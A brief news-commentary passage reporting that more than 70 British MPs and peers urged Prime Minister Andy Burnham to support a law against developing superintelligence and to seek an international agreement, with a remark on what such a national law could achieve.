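Politicians elsewhere are further along. The Jakarta Post reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers have urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a law against developing superintelligence and to seek an international agreement. A British law could not stop a training run in Texas, but it might lead another parliament to pass a similar one.
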